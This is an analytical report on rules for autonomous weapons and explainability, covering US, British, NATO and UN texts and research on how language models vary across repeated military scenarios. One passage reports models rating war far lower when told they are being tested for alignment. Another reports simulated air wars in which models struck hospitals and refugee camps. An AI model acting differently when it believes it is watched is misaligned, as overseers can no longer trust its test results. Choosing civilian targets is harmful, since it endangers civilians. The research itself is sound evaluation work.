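The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates actions. A new chapter on the future of targeting foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of rivals may require "completely autonomous systems".

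Suppose an officer asks software to search for a missile launcher, and it returns three possible locations. No attack happens unless the officer chooses one. In the arrangement predicted in the new chapter, software might spot the launcher on its own, assign a drone and begin the mission while the officer watches. The attack may then go ahead unless the officer stops it, so the officer quickly needs a reason to intervene. An explanation that takes a minute to read may help the officer choose a location but be useless for deciding whether to stop an attack.

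Bloomberg's report also quoted a Pentagon official as saying that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future. But the statement is not a rule, and Directive 3000.09 already permits autonomous weapons. An AI that starts an attack under supervision could fit the directive's existing category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. People could also disagree about which decisions are "critical" and therefore need a person.

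The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply them. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting warns that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for following the law of war, whatever tools they use. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent mistakes, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. Such a check would be easy to explain because the reviewer could look at the same map.

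### Whether the definitions fit generative models

Critics and defenders disagreed about the directive before anyone tried to control drone swarms with language models. When the Pentagon revised it in 2023, an official quoted by the Department of Defense called the new version "a clarification, not a major change", and leaders considered the 2012 text fundamentally sound. Human Rights Watch agreed that little had changed but saw this as a fault, calling the directive an inadequate response to serious ethical, legal and accountability concerns. Breaking Defense noted in *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) that the revision added pages of principles and flow charts but still did not forbid autonomous weapons.

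A more technical objection, prompted by generative models, is that the definitions were written with a single weapon in mind. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. For example, a drone might look semi-autonomous because it attacks only the target it receives from an orchestrator, the planning software that assigns targets to each drone. The orchestrator carries no explosive, so its developer might argue that it isn't a weapon. Taken separately, neither the drone nor the orchestrator would then go to senior review, even if no person had selected any of the targets.

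In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) takes the more moderate position that the definitions need tightening and that much of the trouble comes from people conflating separate terms, including newer ones such as "agentic warfare".

Tan has the better case, because a fair reading of the directive closes most of the gap that worries CSIS. The directive's glossary defines an operator as "a person". When software assigns a target, then, no operator has selected it, and a drone that attacks it can't be classed as semi-autonomous on the basis of operator selection. The directive also defines an autonomous weapon by what the system can do, whatever technology it uses, so the definition applies to a language model as well as to older software.

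However, a programme in a hurry has an incentive to choose a more convenient reading than the fair one. An update could remove the doubt by stating that a weapon system includes any remote software that assigns its targets. It could also specify when a description in words counts as selecting a target, and which changes to a model require another review. These would be small amendments. Clearer definitions would not satisfy Human Rights Watch's separate demand for stronger limits on autonomous weapons.

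### Records, staff and a push for speed

The Pentagon added a more specific duty to keep records in August 2026, when its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed an instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software". Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that it took effect on 8 September. Software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software". The record goes into a package of evidence similar to a software bill of materials (a list of a program's components). A person must review and approve any change by AI to safety-critical or security-critical functions, and developers remain fully accountable for code a model wrote.

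The rule on records covers AI as a programming tool. If a language model helps write a drone's navigation software, the team has to record which model it was. If another language model then plans the drone's missions, the rule does not require a log of its plans. A model that turns a commander's order into code is harder to classify, because it generates software during the mission itself. The instruction also requires reviewers to check AI-generated code before it joins a codebase. That suits a program that engineers will maintain for years, but a script that a drone runs once and deletes may never join a codebase.

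The instruction also requires parts of the department to set performance benchmarks for each AI capability and monitor them continuously during operation. MeriTalk reports that the coding services must also let designated authorities audit how people use them. These requirements would help an investigator establish which software was on a drone and how well it normally worked.

The Pentagon may not have the people to carry out such duties. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six responsible AI tenets from 2021. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the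 system after deployment.

Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The tenets come from a memo, which Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out gives them less force than a department instruction. The five ethical principles carry more authority for weapons because Directive 3000.09 incorporates them. But the same staff shortage affects both. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had permission to hire 10 people in 2023, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts.

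Meanwhile, the department's leaders want to move faster. Its AI strategy, a January 2026 memo, calls for an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), the department will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon sent into combat is in operational use, whatever its buyers call the purchase. If the weapon needs senior review, officials must approve it before then or obtain a waiver, even if they call the deployment a test.

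### The claim about every decision

The Pentagon sometimes requires people to explain each decision. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones. Under the order, anyone who rejects a request to use such a defence must send a signed explanation to the task force in charge. Directive 3000.09 contains no similar requirement for the output of an AI system.

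A defender of the common claim could cite the words "auditable" and "explainable" and the link between the design standard and the possible harm. If a mistaken output could kill civilians, reviewers might reasonably ask for a record of each output that leads to a strike. They might also doubt that staff can explain a technology if they can't explain its individual outputs. These are good reasons for reviewers to demand such records and explanations for a targeting model, but they don't change what the text requires, and they are much weaker for a model that chooses a route or turns the drone by a few degrees.

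A rule that covered every output would also be hard to carry out. Eight drones that each make a decision every four seconds would make 2,400 in 20 minutes. A reviewer who spent one minute on each justification would need 40 hours. And if the model had written the justifications, the reviewer would still not know whether they reflected how it had actually made the decisions.

The claim therefore misdescribes published United States policy. The directive holds people responsible for each use of a weapon, and investigators can ask a commander why he trusted a system in the conditions of that day. To answer well, he would need the test results, the limits set on the mission and a record of what the system showed him. The directive requires the tests and the limits, but it has no explicit rule that the weapon must save that record. A programme could add such a rule to its own contract without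 waiting for the update.

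## What British, NATO and international rules require

Unlike American policy, the law of armed conflict applies to every army. The main treaty on attacks, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, dates from 1977. Britain has ratified it, but the United States has not. The United States does accept many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states because they follow it out of a sense of legal duty.

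A commander needs to know certain facts about a weapon to apply the Protocol's rules to it, and an investigator needs the same facts to judge the commander. This need is the legal reason for wanting an account of what a machine did, although the Protocol contains nothing about explainable AI.

### What a commander has to know before an attack

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

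The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, gives an example in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). An army uses a civilian bus to carry soldiers, and the bus returns to ordinary service before a strike.

Suppose a commander activates an autonomous weapon against that bus at noon, and the soldiers get off at half past twelve. For distinction, the commander needs to know whether the weapon could detect the change. It probably couldn't, since the bus looks the same from above. For proportionality, he needs to estimate how many civilians will be near the bus when the weapon strikes, and judge what military advantage stopping the bus would bring. The drone's cameras may help with the estimate, but the advantage depends on a wider plan that the model on board may never have received. For precautions, he needs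 to know how old his information is, what other means he has, and whether anyone could still stop the weapon at half past twelve.

The law judges commanders' decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an investigator needs to know what that information was. A record of what the commander's screen showed is important evidence.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes from these rules that the commander must assess in advance every strike an autonomous weapon could make, throughout the area and period in which it is active, because the user doesn't choose the exact target, time or place of a strike. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits.

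A rough calculation supports it. Suppose 30 civilian vehicles an hour cross an area, and an image recogniser mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a military one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one among *n* vehicles is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

In ten minutes, five vehicles pass and the chance is about 2.5%. Over six hours, 180 vehicles pass and the chance rises to about 59%, though the recogniser is equally good and explainable in both cases. Limiting the mission to ten minutes therefore protects civilians more than adding a written reason to every identification.

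### Reviewing new weapons and holding commanders responsible

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers need to know the weapon's intended targets and surroundings, how often it fails in those surroundings, what it does when it loses its radio link, and which limits it can't override. They might approve a weapon for use on the open sea but not in towns. An explanation of what the weapon's AI model generally relies on could also help them judge whether test results from one place will hold in another.

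A review covers the weapon as tested, so a later change of model can undermine it. The United Nations group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) has been drafting possible rules, and its *Rolling text* (2025) calls for a new check whenever a modification has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. In a later session, the United Kingdom preferred "material" because weapons lawyers know that term better. Replacing the language model in an orchestrator should meet either test if that model influences which objects the drones attack.

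Compliance with Article 36 is uneven. Ukraine pointed out at the same session that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some parties to it have none.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are liable for an unlawful attack if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that subordinates were breaking the law and did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish it. A drone can't be a subordinate who broke the law, because the law places its duties on people and states. A prosecutor has to look for a person, such as an officer who used the weapon in conditions it was unfit for, or a general who knew of this and let it continue.

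The useful evidence is therefore about what people knew and did. Suppose three units report that a drone has mistaken farm lorries for military ones, and headquarters keeps sending it to farming country, where it makes the same mistake again. An investigator would need the reports, the names of the people who read them, and the orders that followed. The model's account of why it chose the latest lorry could help an engineer find the fault, but would do little to establish what the general in command knew.

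### JSP 936 and NATO's principle

British policy comes closer to requiring explanations. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive for people who develop, buy or use AI in British defence. It puts into practice five ethical principles from the ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The principle of "understanding" requires relevant individuals to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build in ways to provide it.

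Including outputs goes further than the American directive, whose clause on explanation covers only technologies and data sources. But the words "relevant" and "appropriate" leave much to judgement. Under the 2022 policy, the understanding people need depends on their role. Operators may need to know what a system is for, where it performs badly and when to leave it switched off, while engineers need to know how it fails. The policy acknowledges that some machine learning is hard to explain fully, so it calls for accountable people to be able to audit either the system or its outputs to a level that satisfies them.

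That "either" matters for language models because testers could compare thousands of flight plans with the orders they were based on, and the accountable officer could accept the results, without anyone knowing how the model had produced any one plan.

Projects must assess their ethical risks, and more serious risks call for more senior approval. A tool that summarises leave policies might need only basic tests and a warning that it can make mistakes, whereas an orchestrator for armed drones would need legal advice and realistic trials. Defence organisations also appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers to oversee how they apply the rules. Projects should keep evidence of the system's intended use, its data, how developers built and tested it, the risks they found and who accepted them. Most of this evidence is about the system, so an investigator could still lack a record of a particular flight.

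Britain may also reduce human involvement in targeting. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported in June 2026 that defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Other NATO countries were debating similar changes.

Published British policy was already looser than this report suggests. The 2022 document requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but allows people to exercise it by setting the weapon's operating limits in advance. Formally dropping human selection would still matter, because nobody would have to look at the object before the strike. The people who set the limits would then need to understand much better how the software chooses targets. The official's argument about military disadvantage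 doesn't remove Britain's duty under Article 57 to verify targets as far as feasible.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains six principles of responsible use, which the alliance kept when it revised the strategy in 2024. One of them, explainability and traceability, calls for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review methods, sources and procedures. It also mentions verification and validation by NATO or its members. The principle doesn't require a reason for each output or a log of each mission.

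The principles are political commitments, so ignoring them doesn't in itself break a treaty. They gain force when a government writes them into its own orders or contracts. Even so, a common standard is useful in NATO because its members have different treaty duties. The United States and Turkey, for example, have not joined Additional Protocol I.

### The Red Cross case against unpredictable weapons

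The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The treaty would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict all others through limits on targets, time, area and the presence of civilians, and require effective human supervision. An ICRC representative stressed in August that the organisation is not calling for a ban on every autonomous weapon (Al-Monitor, 2026).

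Existing law prohibits weapons that users can't reliably direct at a military objective or whose effects they can't limit as the law requires. The argument about unpredictable weapons is that some machine-learning software works in opaque ways, for instance by continuing to change after activation. Users then can't understand, predict or explain its output, so they lose control over the effects and may be using a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature.

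This argument depends mainly on prediction. Landmines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, are easy to explain, but many states banned the anti-personnel kind because nobody controls who will step on one. Conversely, a warship might use a target-recognition system that nobody can fully explain, but fire only at incoming missiles over empty sea while a sailor supervises. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons today in ways much like this.

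The "or" in the ICRC's wording could therefore make the ban too broad. If a weapon were banned only because its decisions couldn't be explained, the ban would cover any weapon in which a large language model selects targets, since nobody can fully explain such a model's choices. The word "sufficiently" allows a more sensible reading, in which the amount of explanation required depends on how tightly other limits restrict the weapon.

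The proposal could also be too narrow, because the ICRC's position paper excludes autonomy used only for navigation and software that only supports human decisions. It would not cover a language model that steers a drone, as AerialVLA does, or one that recommends targets to an officer. An ICRC Q&A page states that distinction, proportionality and precautions also apply to these uses.

### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

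The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. The expert group had until 2026 to agree on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

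The group's text of December 2025 doesn't use the words "predictable" or "explainable", but it says states may not use a weapon if they can't anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. They should also limit the weapon's types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, test it in realistic simulations, train its operators and give them "understandable human-machine interfaces".

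Under the GGE on LAWS text, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. This measure is relevant to Fury because Scout AI has not said whether a changed plan goes back to the commander.

By July 2026 the draft included the missing words. According to the ICRC working paper, paragraph 39(c) required the operation and functioning of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The experts argued over nearly all of these terms at their last meeting, from 31 August to 4 September, according to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

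Mexico welcomed the new wording as a foundation for human control and accountability. Peru wanted to keep predictability and reliability and to mention the traceability and explainability of a weapon's effects. Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as common sense, since any responsible user would want both. But delegations including the United Arab Emirates asked what standard a weapon would have to meet. Australia and Singapore favoured a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia wanted a weapon to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement.

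The British delegate said the terms have no distinct legal meaning. She proposed that a system's performance, behaviour and outputs be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use, which closely matches the principle in JSP 936. She also suggested dropping "traceable". She described it as the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, which explainability nearly covers.

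Dropping the word "traceability" would have been a mistake, because understanding a weapon doesn't produce a record of what it did. Traceability is also easier to verify, because inspectors can check whether a log exists but may argue for years about whether an explanation is good enough.

The next draft, however, gave explainability less weight. On the day before adoption, Chile regretted that it no longer ranked equally with predictability, reliability and traceability, according to the UN transcript. Several states also regretted the removal of a paragraph against making or acquiring weapons that can't comply with the law.

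The group adopted its report by consensus after talks that ran late into the night. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgement, among other things, and that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots thought the text had been substantially weakened in the last hours. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented the report at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said its risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Understanding the weapon's likely effects in advance doesn't amount to a duty to justify each output.

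Shortly before adoption, the chair also clarified that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group did not adopt proposals based on a system's designed purpose or primary function. Like the American directive, the definition distinguishes between a particular formation that people have selected and a category of targets from which the system chooses. But the directive's semi-autonomous category depends on how designers intend the weapon to work, so a developer would find it harder to avoid the UN definition by claiming to have built a drone only for narrower orders.

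Turkey joined the consensus with reservations. According to the UN transcript, it understood the text to create no new legal obligations and not to require constant human control or the sharing of proprietary technology, source code or training data. On that reading, an outside investigator could not rely on the text to obtain a supplier's training data.

### Two more years of talks

When the treaty's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference, a large majority of states wanted to go further. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' text. In October, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to the ICRC statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

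Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations but failed, Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Early on 21 November, the conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

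Advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia, and activists also accused the United States of blocking stronger language. According to the UN transcript of the September preparatory meeting, Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. According to Reuters, both Russia and the United States prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. Turkey opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument.

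Austria took the opposite view at the same meeting, warning that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing. Britain and China were less specific. Britain wanted a mandate that could win broad support and preserve the September consensus, while China supported developing rules within the Convention and asked for terms acceptable to everyone.

Views on explanation didn't follow these divisions closely. Chile, Mexico and Britain all wanted explainability in the text, though Britain was more cautious about the form of any agreement. The wording on explanation was still unsettled, and so were other parts of the text. The ICRC wanted to restore a rule that restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. That rule would have excluded the bus as a target, so the commander would not have had to guess who was on board.

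The experts could make progress in the next two years by separating what people must know before a strike from what they must record for later review. Commanders need to anticipate a weapon's effects within set limits, and tests can measure how well they do so. A state could accept a duty to keep mission records for investigators without settling what counts as an explanation of a large model. Turkey's reservation need not prevent this, since a mission log doesn't have to contain source code or training data.

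## Language models given the same military scenario many times

A commander can anticipate what a weapon will do only if it behaves much the same way each time or varies within known limits. Language models often give different answers to the same request. Researchers have measured this variation by giving models the same military scenarios many times. Engineers can remove much of it, but a model that always gives the same answer to the same request may still be hard to predict.

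### How a model picks its next token

The probabilities that a language model gives to possible next tokens start out as scores. A formula called softmax converts them:

probability of option *i* = exp(*sᵢ* / *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*sⱼ* / *T*) over all options *j*

Here *s* is an option's score, exp is the exponential function and *T* is the temperature, which the person running the model can usually set. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, and a high one reduces them.

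Suppose a model planning a drone's route has only three options, with scores of 2 for east, 1 for west and 0 for holding position. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability of east is therefore 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or 66.5%.

| Temperature | East | West | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
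| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The software then draws one option at random according to these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, an officer who submitted the same order three times would get east all three times in only 29% of cases. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the option with the highest score, which is east.

The computer makes the draw with a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but is determined by a starting number called the seed. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain that a run repeats exactly if the seed, model, input, settings and numerical environment all stay the same. Random sampling is therefore the easiest cause of variation to control.

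Hydari and Iqbal show how a small difference in a language model's output, which may not matter in a chatbot's answer, can grow when software acts on it. One changed token can lead to a different action and therefore a different observation, which becomes part of the model's next input. For example, a drone that turns west instead of east sees different ground, so its next decision starts from different images.

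Fixing the random seed also doesn't guarantee that the model receives the same input. If the software adds the time, battery level and latest map to an officer's order, the same sentence typed at noon and at dusk gives the model two different inputs.

### Rounding and other people's requests

A language model's answers often vary even at temperature zero, the setting that should make them identical. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model does an enormous number of these additions, and when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one it picks.

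Graphics processors run many calculations at once, and these finish in no fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that this is mostly not why language models give different answers to the same prompt, though many engineers think it is. The company's researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time.

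They traced the problem to batching. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the processor divides up its sums, which changes the order of the additions. An officer's flight plan could therefore depend on how busy the server was when he asked for it, even though no information passes between users.

To measure the effect, the researchers sent a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, and a reader would hardly notice the difference, but the answers diverged further from there. A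 similar near-tie would matter more if the model were choosing between two bridges in a military scenario.

Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the routines responsible with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely available program for running language models, built on this work.

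A model on a drone's own computer usually serves only that drone, so its batch size can stay constant, which should largely remove this cause of variation. Hardware differences may still cause some. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared two types of graphics processor and found slightly more variation in the probability of the most likely token on one than on the other. Two drones running the same model on different processors might therefore produce different plans from the same order.

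Repeatable outputs can also help an army detect changes to a model it buys from a supplier. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that compared such outputs to detect whether a provider had quietly swapped a model for a cheaper or less precise version. An army could save a set of test orders with their exact outputs, then resend the orders every week. If the outputs changed, something in the system had changed too. If the model's outputs normally varied between runs, the army would need many runs and some statistics to detect such a change.

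### Twenty answers to one crisis

The first detailed measurements of inconsistency in military recommendations used models that are now obsolete. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models a fictional confrontation between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. Each model recommended a course of action to the president in free-form text. The researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1, compared every pair of answers (190 pairs), and repeated the process 20 times for each model.

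The researchers scored each pair of texts from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated). To interpret the scores, they first compared ordinary texts with versions altered in known ways. Swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

All five models scored well above what a change of wording alone would produce. In one pair of answers from GPT-4, which scored 0.73, both texts recommended talks through the United Nations, but the rest of the advice differed. The first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for the time being. The second recommended spending $200 million on automated defences for the naval force and letting sailors use non-lethal measures such as flares. An adviser could defend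 either course, but a president who received only one answer would not know that the model could just as easily have given the other.

Lowering the temperature made the responses more consistent, but even at 0.2, the OpenAI models' inconsistency scores stayed above the level the researchers expected for texts with the same meaning.

### How much newer models vary

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger repeated test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, using eight later models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by placing different countries in the leading role and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times at a temperature of 1, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

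Half of the scenarios were about escalation and offered five choices, ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of these prompts. Gemini was the most consistent at 72%, and DeepSeek the least at 25%. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

The answers were less random than the 43% figure suggests. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row in only 44% of cases (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). The researchers also shuffled the order of the options for every run, which may account for some of the disagreement. Switching between nuclear and non-nuclear answers is harder to excuse, because those choices differ so much in their consequences.

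Consistency also depended heavily on the question. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, the five answers matched 99% of the time and were nearly always against. When they asked whether a country should cooperate with an arms-control agreement, the answers matched 65% of the time. Both questions had two possible answers, so the number of options doesn't explain the difference. The models apparently favored one answer strongly on the first question and were almost evenly divided between the two answers on many versions of the second.

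Small models, the kind that could fit on a drone, have a similar weakness. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports that they answered inconsistently when researchers repeated standard multiple-choice questions.

### Civilian targets in simulated air wars

Variation in wording or strategy is tolerable if every answer stays within the law. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested whether models stay within the law when they pick targets. In his simulations, six fictional countries fought an air war over 14 turns, with the same model deciding for all of them. Each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomatic messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike.

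Five of the strikes were on military targets. Another five were on "dual-use" objects such as bridges and power stations, which an army may sometimes attack lawfully. The last five were on plainly civilian places, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, setting ten in each of three regions.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
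|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than either of the other two models to attack a civilian target at least once. The differences in dual-use strikes were small enough to be due to chance, and the region made little difference to civilian strikes. The average expected death toll of a civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall based each strike's expected toll on three historical attacks of the same kind.

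The numbers are useful for comparing the models with one another but are weak evidence of how any of them would behave in a real headquarters. Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the actions are strikes may encourage striking, and that he had no human players for comparison. All three models are also well out of date. The rise over time is more useful to anyone planning to let a model revise its own plan during a mission, because a test of single decisions would have missed it.

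### One added sentence

Current models are still sensitive to small changes in a prompt. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described five factors, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, as either low or high. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times.

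Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 26.8 almost to zero. In the original experiment, the probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. After the sentence was added, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12, mainly because the probability of success now counted for less.

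The new sentence tells the model that someone is testing it, so this is more than a rewording. Chupilkin points out that the result doesn't show that any model was trying to deceive its examiners. But it is awkward for military testers, because if a model can tell a test from a mission, how it behaves in the test may be a poor guide to how it behaves on the mission, however many times they repeat the test.

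Changing the situation can affect a model's behavior as much as changing the prompt. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75% of those with a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse, winning all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline. The games were few, but the open-ended results alone would have been a poor guide to how either model performed under a deadline.

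### From a national crisis to a drone's order

The models in these experiments worked from text, without camera images, and did not control a drone or any other vehicle. Researchers asked them what a country should do, a question on which experts disagree, whereas a response to an order to photograph a bridge is plainly right or wrong. Jensen and colleagues also warn that a model in service, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the base models they tested. Their 43% figure therefore does not measure the consistency of an onboard flight planner.

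A language model's answers should vary less when its task is narrower, as a drone's often is. Shrivastava and colleagues found less variation when they followed their opening scenario with a specific incident and asked for a response to it. They suggest this was because there were fewer reasonable responses. Turning a spoken order into a destination is an even narrower task, so a model doing that should vary less than one advising a president.

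An orchestrator's work is more like the simulations because it makes a long series of decisions, each based on the results of the last, and has to weigh goals against one another when drones drop out. Drinkall's finding that harm grew over 14 turns is therefore a stronger reason to test an orchestrator over a whole mission than to worry about a model that translates one order.

The experimental method applies to drones better than the percentages do. Testers could submit each of several hundred orders 20 times, varying the wording and the sequence of the options, and record where the drone would have gone. They should compare the routes rather than the text of the plans, because two plans can describe the same route in quite different words, and two nearly identical plans can differ by one digit in a coordinate and send the drone to different villages.

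### Why a repeatable model can still surprise its user

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested the effect of rewording alone, using 20 versions of their prompt with the same meaning and setting the temperature to zero to remove random sampling. The answers still differed in meaning, by about as much as answers to a single wording at a temperature of 0.2 (somewhat less for GPT-4). In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that equivalent rewordings can cause more inconsistency than sampling. The results support this less clearly, because the larger differences came from prompts that changed the crisis, the country or the model's role, and a different crisis may deserve a different answer.

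Even the modest result supports the distinction between determinism and predictability in the bridge example. There, a small change of wording led a deterministic model to send its drone over the village. If officers might phrase an order in 50 ways and two of them always go wrong, nobody knows which two until somebody has tried them. Fixed limits such as a geofence help more than determinism does, because they can confine the drone to acceptable routes even when the model's output varies.

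Limits on a model's options have to match the danger. In Drinkall's simulations, removing the five civilian targets from the list would have cut direct civilian strikes to zero for all three models, but it would not have made any of them more consistent. Real buildings also have to be labeled first, and if the software labels a hospital as a barracks, a rule against striking hospitals won't protect it.

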